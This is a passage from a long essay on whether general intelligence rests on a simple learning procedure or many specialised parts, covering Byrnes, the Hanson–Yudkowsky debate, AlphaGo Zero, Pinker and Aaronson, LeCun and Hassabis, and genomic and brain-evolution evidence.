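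But a general intelligence may not need most of these rewards. Byrnes thinks it probably needs curiosity, at least early on, and perhaps an inborn tendency to pay attention to people and language. With curiosity alone, it might never move on from finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. He doubts that it needs human social instincts, because high-functioning sociopaths have very unusual social instincts and still understand science and carry out elaborate plans. On this view, much of the steering part's complexity explains why people care about fairness or fear spiders, and has little to do with how they come to understand physics.

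The example of sociopaths shows that general intelligence survives large changes in social instincts, but not that it would develop without any. Byrnes himself says sociopaths have some, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys.

### A core that language models may lack

By June 2025 Byrnes was arguing that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which nobody has found yet and which language models don't have. His main evidence is that humans invented farming, computers and rockets all with the same brain design, which has to fit into a rather small genome. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but no simulation based on them can do anything of much practical use. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

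One objection is that someone would have found a simple learning procedure by now. He replies that people also took a long time to put wheels on suitcases.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) explains why he doesn't think language models have this algorithm. When the next letter in the training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same situation. Training therefore turns an observation directly into behaviour. People don't learn this way. Someone who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream finds out what happens to people who queue there, but joins the queue only if she wants ice cream. She might take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

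Byrnes attributes about 99 per cent of a language model's competence to imitation, and illustrates this with invented numbers. Before training, a model might have a 10^−50 chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Imitating human text raises the chance to 0.1 per cent, and later training with feedback and rewards raises it to 30 per cent. The first step doubles the chance about 156 times and the second about eight times, so imitation accounts for 95 per cent of the doublings. But the last eight doublings turn a program that almost always fails into a useful one, so counting doublings may understate what rewards contribute.

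Byrnes also thought that imitation could not naturally go beyond existing human knowledge. This now looks wrong, because AI systems have since proved new theorems, including the results on quantum computers and fluids that Genewein and colleagues describe. He had allowed that training with rewards might matter more as developers expanded it. In the later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he still expected a qualitatively different kind of AI and described what such training adds as a "thin layer".

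His other main example is language. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. He says a language model that had never seen grammatical text wouldn't do the same. One reader of his essay pointed to a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which simulated agents started with no language and came to use symbols with recognisable meanings. Those symbols were far from a full grammar, but the experiment suggests that the task matters as well as the algorithm. Training a model only to continue existing text doesn't reward it for inventing a language.

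Byrnes expects that if the core is simple, progress will be sudden once somebody finds it. He guesses that going from a first impressive version to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research, and that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. A reader objected that storing the brain's 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, roughly 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte card.

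Sutton and Byrnes both want a general procedure that learns nearly everything else, but Sutton's argument depends on huge amounts of computation and Byrnes expects to need very little. This disagreement about hardware doesn't settle how long the learning procedure is.

### Whether current methods already contain it

Several readers replied that the simple core may already exist. Engineers have built alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and some perform about as well but not much better. One reader inferred that the exact design matters little and that most gains come from scale. He added that the transformer and its training method are already simple, and suspected that people overlook this because they imagine the brain's unknown algorithm must be simpler. Another reader answered that all these designs might have a common weakness because they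 take the same general approach.

A reader who had worked on models of the brain made a more specific proposal. The cortex and the transformer both seem to build a large predictive model of the world, so the biggest difference between brains and language models may be that language models have nothing like the brain's older regions. General intelligence would then be a language model with some additional parts. This is nearly the reverse of Byrnes's view, although it divides the brain in much the same way.

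Sutton doesn't think language models are enough either. He considers them roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page about the company the two researchers founded. He and Javed think the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep correcting its approximations and can never finish learning. They want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

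Some readers thought that Byrnes had left out most of what makes a human brain useful: five to fifteen years of training, a body that gives it accurate feedback, and adults to learn from. One reader knew of brilliant people with little schooling but of none who had grown up without human company. Byrnes answered that bright, curious children can teach themselves mathematics or programming from a library or the internet. He thought a programmer could easily provide an adequate training environment, for instance by combining full access to the internet with existing simulations in which the AI could move about and stack blocks.

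His suggestion is easy to carry out only because other people have already filled the internet. A programmer can give an AI access to it in a few lines of code, just as Karpathy's short script reads a list of names. But if the AI learns engineering from the internet, much of what it knows will come from centuries of human work. A short learning procedure can explain how a mind absorbs a culture, even if the procedure could not produce that culture by itself in any reasonable time.

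### Is general intelligence compact?

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, another online essay, asks whether one method could efficiently handle all the kinds of problem that arise in the real world without being a collection of narrower methods. A method can have a short description without being compact in this sense. AIXI, for example, has a one-line formula but isn't compact, because it works by consulting every possible program.

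If intelligence is compact, a machine that gets better at predicting one kind of thing should reliably get better at predicting others, including kinds it has never encountered. If intelligence is instead an ensemble of narrow methods, skill in one domain won't necessarily help in another, and the machine will have to learn each one separately.

The essay leans towards the ensemble, mainly because of how people see. Damage to one region of the brain can leave someone unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition leaves people able to recognise faces but not objects. Babies of six months can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay treats this as strong evidence against a fully general algorithm for perception. But babies see many more human faces than monkey faces, so a general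 learning procedure could also produce this specialisation. The example is therefore better evidence about the finished system than about how it developed.

A machine might use one process for everything or a fixed set of specialised processes. A commenter on the essay added a third possibility, that it might create new specialised processes whenever it needs them, as people often seem to do. The author replied that this was mostly what "ensemble" had meant in the essay. If so, an ensemble is compatible with what Sutton and Cannell propose, since a short learning procedure could produce all the specialised parts.

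Suppose a machine uses one procedure to learn ten unrelated subjects, each of which takes 100 hours and produces a separate skill. Learning chess first won't help with the other nine, which still take 900 hours. But if someone makes the procedure twice as fast, the total falls from 1,000 hours to 500. In a machine with ten separate, fixed learning methods, the same improvement to the chess method would save only 50 hours. Poor transfer between finished skills therefore isn't evidence against a simple learning procedure. A better test is whether one change to the procedure speeds up learning in many unfamiliar subjects.

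Byrnes contrasts how people learn a job with how current AI is trained for one. To make an AI run a restaurant, he expects today's developers to collect emails and files from successful owners, or to build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. People learn to run restaurants without this preparation. He thinks a single future design will learn such jobs as people do, by trying things and working out what it doesn't understand. A reader replied that this difference would matter much less if AI systems could collect the data and build the simulations themselves. Byrnes answered that this work is often slow or expensive, and that sometimes the necessary data don't exist.

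## The case that there is no single general intelligence to build

Byrnes thinks today's developers have to prepare an AI for each job separately because nobody has found the right learning algorithm. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that one exists. He sees a mind as a large stock of tools and pieces of knowledge, each useful for only some tasks, and thinks it improves mostly through small gains from many contributors. If he is right, no project will reach general intelligence by discovering one key idea.

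Hanson defended this view against Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a scenario in which one AI improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of this scenario, in which a small team finds "a big innovation in AI software architecture". Much of the debate was about speed and power, but it depended on how much difference any such innovation could make.

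### Architecture and content

One of Hanson's first examples was the inventor Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hardly anyone has understood a major technology so early, but the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the feedback had been too weak, because a better text editor helps a programmer without changing her brain, whereas an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with.

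Hanson also listed the conditions under which one competitor gets far ahead of the others. One of them is "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Suppose a product has 100 design choices, each worth one point, and every team has an even chance of getting each one right. The average score is 50, and nearly all teams score between 35 and 65. If there are only four choices, worth 25 points each, the average is still 50, but one team in 16 scores 100. Hanson thinks minds are much more like the product with 100 choices.

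Their most direct argument about architecture was over Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts as logical statements. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, who had earlier written EURISKO, thought that researchers overrated architecture and that a lack of knowledge held AI back. In 1993 he and his colleague Guha wrote, "Sooner or later, someone has to bite the Content bullet." Hanson found this plausible. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, because no other collection came close in size and scope.

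Yudkowsky considered almost all of Cyc's knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue, he argued, would play exactly as before. Cyc might still count to four, but nothing else in it would have any connection with the real world. Hanson replied that if someone replaced every word a person spoke or heard with a new random one, that person couldn't hold a conversation either.

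Language models have since made this test harder to interpret. They receive words and word fragments as arbitrary numbers, so renaming them all consistently before training would not change what the models learn, yet the models can hold a conversation. Links between labels contain far more usable information than Yudkowsky's test suggests, although extracting it took a learning algorithm and an enormous amount of text.

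Yudkowsky's other argument was about chimpanzees, which share about 95 per cent of our DNA and much of our brain anatomy. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs that read "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Since a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, Yudkowsky saw no hope in giving Cyc more sentences. He thought people underestimate the brain's algorithms because they can't observe them by introspection, and that they have to look at another species to see those algorithms vary. Hanson answered that computers already do many things no one can train a chimpanzee to do, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to start from.

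Whether architecture or content matters more to intelligence is a separate question from whether intelligence is simple or complex. Yudkowsky's architecture could be a large machine with many designed parts, as it was in 2002. The content Hanson valued could come from people typing in facts for decades, or from one short procedure that reads a library. In 2008 neither of them had seen such a procedure work on a large scale.

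### Cities, codes and ecosystems

Hanson's later posts explain why he expects so little from a theory of intelligence. In "Is the City-ularity Near?", a 2010 post reprinted in the debate volume, he compares a mind to New York. By one estimate, the land in and around the city was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people had organized what was on it. Nobody fully understands that organization. He then imagines "super-duper smarties" who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, use it to design a perfect one and take over the world with the profits. He says no one worries about this because cities work well when people get lots of details right. He thinks the parts of a mind also depend on each other in intricate ways, so minds improve best gradually.

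Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter also describes the mind as a system of interdependent parts, but he wanted designers to build crude versions of all of them at once. Hanson thinks nobody will ever know enough to do this. Gradient descent can improve interdependent parts gradually without understanding them. It produces very many small gains, as Hanson would expect, but they come from one procedure and need no community of contributors.

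Hanson made a similar joke in "The Betterness Explosion", a June 2011 post. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists it among Hanson's main pieces on AI. In this one, someone finds a general theory of how to make things better and applies it to the theory itself. A reader objected that better tea and better cars have no common mechanism, while different kinds of intelligent behaviour may well have one. Hanson replied that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be pretty much a theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but are unlikely to add much power. That is the point in dispute, so the joke will persuade only readers who already agree with him.

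*Irreducible Detail*, another of Hanson's posts, makes a more careful argument by listing fields in which we know that general theories have limits. Cryptographers don't expect to find one method that breaks every code, because breaking a code takes knowledge specific to that code. Financial theory can describe the overall distribution of investment returns, but it implies that predicting the return on a particular share is usually very hard, since anyone who could do it cheaply would become enormously rich. Ecologists can explain in general terms why species fit their surroundings, but can't deduce the details of a particular forest.

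Hanson adds intelligence to the list. He thinks human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules that are "not-fully-general", and that people use many of them for each task. The modules wouldn't work in every possible universe, but they often work in ours. He also thinks that ordinary software is similar, and that the architecture organizing the modules usually matters much less than having more and better modules.

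The ecosystem example can also support the other side. Nobody can deduce a forest from the theory of natural selection, but natural selection produced the forest, and its rule is very short. A mind could likewise contain much incompressible detail that a simple learning procedure had acquired from the world. Hanson's examples are good evidence that an intelligent system must contain or look up many specific facts, but weaker evidence that people have to supply those facts piece by piece.

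### What AlphaGo Zero added

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to evaluate positions, and were first trained on the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero used one network and started with only the rules. It played against itself, searching ahead from the moves its network suggested, and trained the network to suggest the moves the search rated best. After three days it was stronger than any human, and it became the strongest version yet.

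In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. As he remembered their debate, Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and special-purpose components to prevent rapid gains, and had explained the human advantage over chimpanzees as a one-time gain from accumulating knowledge through culture. He argued that DeepMind had instead discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and improved its program. DeepMind had also moved far ahead of everyone else without buying components from many other companies. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against this speed, since "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

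Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman abilities. Programs sort lists better than any person, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, predicts better than people in many fields. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. He accepted that architecture matters a lot inside a simple tool, but said that for most real problems, programmers combine simple tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity becomes their main difficulty.

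He also distinguished a product from an economy. A small team can sometimes make one product much better with one idea, but a nation's output is the sum of a great many products, so it grows much more steadily. A human-level AI would need abilities about as broad as a nation's, and a Go program's are closer to one product's. He asked anyone who thought AI software was different to collect a dataset of software projects and show that innovations in AI are unusually large and general. (Later researchers have tried to measure whether progress in AI comes from few ideas or many.)

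The rules of Go fit on a page, and all knowledge of good play follows from them, so AlphaGo Zero could produce its own content through self-play. But a program couldn't use self-play to learn which drugs damage the liver or what a court decided last year. Yudkowsky anticipated that Hanson's side might fall back on the claim that the wider world contains many hard-won facts that even a very fast AI couldn't absorb quickly. He asked them to state this assumption openly, because he thought the world would end if it was false. He doubted the assumption because people absorb such facts from each other all the time.

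### Pinker's gadgets and Aaronson's Einstein

The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further than Hanson and calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. His essay appeared in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who added a reply. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, whether a basketball strategy is intelligent depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and can also depend on whether it plays by professional or college rules. He sees no reason to care whether the best driving program would also make a good babysitter. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that we should expect "just better and better gadgets" rather than a wonder algorithm.

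Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition of general intelligence. Instead he described something that almost anyone would call superintelligent, an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If the brain is a kind of computer, as both men accept, such a machine is possible in principle, because a program could simulate Einstein's neurons.

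Pinker answered that Einstein was unexceptional in many areas. In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much. If the right theory takes n bits to write down, there are 2^n candidates of that length. A machine that searches a thousand times as fast (about 2^10) can therefore find theories only about ten bits longer in the same time. Aaronson replied that his imaginary AI was a sped-up copy of Einstein, so it already had Einstein's talent for skipping nearly all the wrong theories. Pinker's stronger point is that science also needs experiments, and a particle accelerator doesn't run faster when physicists think faster.

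The example of a sped-up Einstein shows that the idea of a superhuman mind makes sense. It doesn't show how many parts such a mind has, because a copy of a brain would have whatever parts the brain has.

Aaronson and Pinker continued their debate in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker had defended *g*, the statistical factor behind IQ scores, and a friend of Aaronson's asked why it couldn't extend beyond the human range. Pinker compared *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may tend to have better sound systems, but you can't learn from the rating how an engine works or how to build a supervehicle. He thought "superintelligence" was like Superman's powers, a list of wishes with no single mechanism behind it.

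Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably ask why anyone would expect one machine to do such different things. Although he would be right that each function would take a great deal of work, he would be wrong to think the device impossible.

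But both sides can use the computer as an example. One fairly simple kind of machine can do all those things because it can run any program, but people had to write a separate program for nearly every one of them. Hanson could point to an ordinary laptop as a small general mechanism with an enormous stock of special-purpose tools. Neither Pinker nor Aaronson settled whether a learning machine would also need people to write its tools.

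### What "general" means to LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that no finite system can be best at everything, so each has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he thought that the brain's architecture and large AI models could both in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that humans evolved to hunt and gather, yet invented chess, modern science and the jumbo jet.

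LeCun answered that they were mostly disagreeing about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. He also gave a counting argument about vision. If the optic nerve had only three fibres, each either on or off, it could send 2^3 = 8 different patterns. A yes-or-no task such as "is there a cat?" assigns an answer to each pattern, so there would be 2^8 = 256 possible tasks. The real nerve has about a million fibres, which makes 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. If the brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible brains. Together, all these brains could therefore perform only a vanishingly small share of the tasks.

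The arithmetic is right, but it would make every computer anyone could build ridiculously specialised too. Nearly all of those tasks are random lists of yes and no with no pattern to learn, like the coin tosses that no short program can print. Hassabis was asking about the problems that come up in our world, and the count doesn't measure how many of those one learner could master. LeCun can deny that humans are general and still expect the learning machinery to be fairly small, because he wants a handful of modules to learn most of what a mind needs.

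### Realists, pluralists and strange intelligence

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard named these positions realist and pluralist in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025). A realist thinks intelligence is a single, universal capacity that science can discover, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. A pluralist thinks there are many different capacities, each tied to a kind of agent in a kind of environment, so ranking them makes no sense. Oldenburg and colleagues present these as the ends of a range, and a researcher may mix them, for instance by believing in one underlying process while testing each skill separately.

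Their main example for pluralism is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far it has gone and in which directions. This method would fail badly in a forest, where an animal that remembers landmarks would do much better. A realist can reply that both animals are solving the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, with methods suited to different conditions. The pluralist answers that only the observer sees one problem, and that the ant merely follows chemical gradients that happened to help its ancestors. This answer fits the example poorly, because an ant that measures distances and directions does seem to be solving a navigation problem.

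The measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed shows what is at stake. It adds up an agent's scores V in all environments μ, each multiplied by a weight w:

Υ = Σ w_μ V_μ

Suppose the only environments are a desert and a forest. An ant scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest, while a bird scores 0.3 and 0.8. If the desert has weight w and the forest has weight 1 − w, the ant's total is 0.1 + 0.8w and the bird's is 0.8 − 0.5w, so the ant counts as more intelligent only when w is above about 0.54. Legg and Hutter take their weights from the length of the programs that describe the environments, but Leike and Hutter showed that those lengths depend on the choice of programming language.

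Pluralism also has a problem, as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If any way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat general intelligence as a matter of degree. A system's intelligence is more general the more kinds of goals it can reach and the more kinds of environments it can reach them in. But they argue that there are so many goals and environments, and so many equally reasonable ways to weight them, that any single score for ranking systems is arbitrary. Humans look general partly because we choose the test. We can't hover in place while dodging softballs or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea.

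Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI's strange, since AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people notice nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see, so such errors don't prove, as critics have claimed, that the program understands nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. We therefore can't infer much about an AI's broader ability from either a bizarre failure on one task or a high IQ score.

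This is sound advice about testing, but it doesn't rule out a machine that is more intelligent than people in every respect. In the example above, an animal that scored 0.95 in the desert and 0.85 in the forest would beat both the ant and the bird whatever the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is unlikely to surpass us in every respect as long as its architecture differs from ours, but that prediction doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale.

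The division between realists and pluralists is also independent of the question of complexity. In 2002, Yudkowsky thought there was one general ability and that it needed a great many designed parts. A pluralist could think that abilities are irreducibly diverse but that one short learning procedure produces all of them, as natural selection produced both the ant and the bird.

### Where the predictions differ

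Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that no amount of data would settle some of these disagreements, because each side interprets the same results differently. When larger models improve on many tests at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better pattern matching on tests that people chose. But Hanson and Pinker also made claims about how people would have to build capable machines, and those are easier to check.

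Hanson wrote in 2008 that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. But AIs that could use ordinary writing came first, and the systems that became widely useful learned from it without needing Cyc. Lenat and Hanson were right that an AI would need an enormous amount of content, since the leading models train on trillions of words and word fragments, but they were wrong that the content had to be put into a special form first.

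In 2022 Pinker wrote that nobody was using GPT-3, then a leading language model, to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. He thought this was because the program only extrapolated text and could not represent intentions. People now use its successors for both, and the same general-purpose models write software and prove new theorems. If every goal needed its own gadget, each of these tasks would have taken a separate engineering project. Self-driving cars fit Pinker's account better. He pointed out that their successes had come from enormous ingenuity directed at that one problem.

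A reader of Hanson's reply about AlphaGo Zero, who leaned towards his view over Yudkowsky's but was still uncertain, suggested a more general test. If Hanson is right, programs should become more complicated as they become more capable, because each new ability needs more parts. Long-run data showing that AI systems gained abilities without gaining complexity would support Yudkowsky's view. Karpathy's *nanochat*, which can train a deeper network with little more than a change to one number, is a small example. A fair measure of complexity would also have to include the tools, filters and safeguards that companies add to the models they sell.

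Some people think the success of one model across many fields has already settled whether there is a general intelligence to build. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of the book *What Is Intelligence?*, argues that it is hard to see how today's AI is not already general. It explains that people began to contrast "narrow" with "general" when they applied the term AI to programs that only read handwriting or played chess, and that a model that can discuss nearly any subject is clearly not narrow in that sense.

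This success is evidence against the idea that engineers must build a separate product for each goal, but it is much weaker evidence against Hanson's picture of what is inside a mind. Another reader of his reply compared the mind to a toolbox, which contains a hammer and a saw but no "wardrobe-builder". Each tool does one small job, and people can combine them to build almost any furniture. A trained network might be such a toolbox, with thousands of tools that nobody designed.

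Breadth alone also can't show how much the fields have in common, because the training text covers all of them. Suppose a model needs 100 million words each on law, medicine and chemistry to reach a certain standard in those fields. If it then reaches the same standard in geology after 20 million words, it has learned something that carries over between fields. If geology takes another 100 million, the skills are separate, although one procedure can still learn them all. If the model can't reach the standard with any amount of text until an engineer adds a part designed for geology, then Hanson and Pinker are right about how to build such a machine. A model that already does well in geology without such a part rules out only the last possibility.

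## What evolution and the human brain show

Until recently, the human brain was the only general intelligence available to study, so researchers on every side of the debate cite it as evidence. They agree that an adult brain is complex but disagree about how much of that complexity comes from genes and how much from experience. The size of the genome limits how much can come from genes.

### How much a genome can hold

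Yudkowsky's figure of 750 megabytes for the human genome comes from its roughly three billion base pairs, at two bits each. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compared the genome's capacity with the brain's wiring, assuming 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes log2(10^11) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Whatever evolution has put into the brain must therefore fit within the genome's capacity, a limit Zador calls a "genomic bottleneck".

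A genome can list every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection needs only 302^2 ≈ 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. Human genes have to supply rules instead. A rule like "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is very short but can specify the wiring of a grid of any size.

The real limit is probably well below 750 megabytes. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) found in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* that repeated sequences make up more than half of most ape chromosomes, and repetition adds length without adding much information. The genome also has to build the rest of the body. But suppose only one per cent of it, or 7.5 megabytes, described the brain. Karpathy's *nanochat* has 8,304 lines, which take up about a third of a megabyte at 40 characters per line. The brain's share could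 hold more than 20 programs of that length, which leaves room for hundreds of separate mechanisms.

Cannell and Zador draw nearly opposite conclusions from the small size of the genome. Cannell thinks that it has to rely on a general learning procedure. Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate and that evolution has found compact rules for producing it. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador argues that innate behaviour evolves because an animal that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth will usually outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up.

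Innate structure and learning often work together. As soon as young rats first leave the nest, cells in the hippocampus start to form a map of the animals' surroundings. The rats are born with the tendency to make these maps but have to learn each one. Zador describes humans as an outlier because we spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. His examples are therefore strong evidence that a genome can encode complicated skills, but weaker evidence that it encodes the skills that set people apart.

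Zador also compares evolution to a learning procedure. Its data are the lives of quadrillions of animals, and the genome stores the results. An AI developer who wanted specialised mechanisms could therefore find them through a similar search instead of designing them by hand.

### A network that grows from a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), Zador and three colleagues later tested whether a short recipe could produce a network that already has a skill. They used a network with about 636,000 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000, represented the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ten binary digits. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly to connect them, so running it on every pair produced the whole large network.

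They trained the large network briefly on digits, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connections, and then used the small network to build a new large one. After 500 rounds, a newly built large network recognised 94 per cent of digits before any training of its own. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and ordinary training reached 98 per cent. The small network was 322 times smaller than the large one. When it was 1,038 times smaller, the large network it built still recognised 79 per cent of digits. On colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, a small network 92 times smaller than the large one gave 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after full training.

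The new networks started out better but didn't learn any faster. Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped that a small genome would keep only the most general features, but the results were mixed. A network built for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections. But when they used the recipe for photographs to build just the first layer of a network that read house numbers, the network got half of them right after 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 when it used the original, uncompressed layer.

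This weakens Cannell's argument that a small genome implies a general learner, since a small genome can evidently encode a fairly complicated skill. But a human genome would have to compress the brain's wiring about 600,000-fold, and Shuvaev and colleagues' best result, on a video game, was about 3,500-fold. They also copied what each network had learned back into its genome, which animals can't do.

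Other researchers have avoided that shortcut. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used an evolutionary search to adjust only how likely different types of cell were to connect. The resulting networks could control movement without any learning.

### Six million years since the chimpanzees

Evolution had little time to turn an ape's brain into a human one. Yoo and colleagues estimate that our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly a quarter of a million generations. If a complicated new mechanism needs many parts, and each part has to spread through the species before the next can depend on it, there wasn't time for very many of them.

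The similarity of human and chimpanzee DNA, which people often cite as further evidence, is a weaker argument than it looks. The usual figure comes from the first chimpanzee genome. According to *What makes us human*, that genome differed from ours by 35 million single letters, or 1.23 per cent, plus about 90 million letters of insertions and deletions. *MUMmer4*, a paper on software for comparing genomes, reports a larger difference, 1.93 per cent, because the program matched more of the two sequences. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape's genome has no simple one-to-one match in another species, although much of this is repetitive DNA.

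Even the lowest figure is large in bits. Recording each single-letter change takes about 9.5 bits, with eight for the distance from the previous change and the rest for the new letter. The 35 million changes therefore take about 40 megabytes, and the insertions and deletions add up to 22 more. Together, that is enough space for nearly 200 programs of *nanochat*'s length. About half of the changes happened in the chimpanzee's lineage, and most of the others probably have no effect. Still, we can't conclude from a figure of one or two per cent that only one or two things changed.

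Counting brain cells gives better evidence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel breaks brain tissue down into a liquid full of cell nuclei and counts the nuclei in samples of it. This gave an average of 86 billion neurons for a human brain, about as many as one would expect in any primate brain of that size. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) she therefore called it "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". (Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questioned whether we really know the number, and Lent (2025) defended it in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*.)

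Primate brains can add neurons with less growth in size than rodent brains can, as Herculano-Houzel explains in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). When the number of neurons increases tenfold, a rodent brain becomes about 35 times as large, because the neurons get bigger, while a primate brain becomes only ten or eleven times as large. A rodent brain the size of ours would have just 12 billion neurons.

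She predicts 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee, about a third of the 86 billion in a human brain. If all the cells that give rise to neurons doubled in each round of division, fewer than two extra rounds would make up the difference, since log2(86/28) ≈ 1.6. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation made the brain grow for longer before birth. This would be similar to training a deeper artificial network by changing one number in the code.

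The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because elephants have more than humans. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that humans would have the most of any animal, but she and her colleagues counted 257 billion in an elephant's brain (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). All but about 6 billion were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Humans do seem to have more neurons in the cerebral cortex. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion for humans and 6 to 11 billion for elephants and whales.

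Evolution also seems to have done more than enlarge the brain. According to *Epigenetic regulation of human-specific gene expression in the prefrontal cortex*, the pattern in which brain genes switch on and off during development changed three to five times as fast in our ancestors as in those of chimpanzees. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old measurements in which the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, takes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. But *A Brain for Speech* calls the relative size of the prefrontal cortex contentious and concludes that this area probably grew along with other higher areas.

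The short time since humans and chimpanzees split is still fairly good evidence that the last step to human intelligence took little new machinery. The abilities they share are much older and could involve any amount of machinery. This is equally consistent with Yudkowsky's 2002 account, in which general intelligence came last and rested on many older parts, and with a simple learning procedure that needed a bigger brain. Zador also thinks that language and reason may be relatively easy to add to a brain like a mouse's. In 2019 he expected AI to need something like a mouse's intelligence first. Language models have since learned to reason without it, which supports his view that reasoning is the easier part, but not his view that mouse-like intelligence has to come first.

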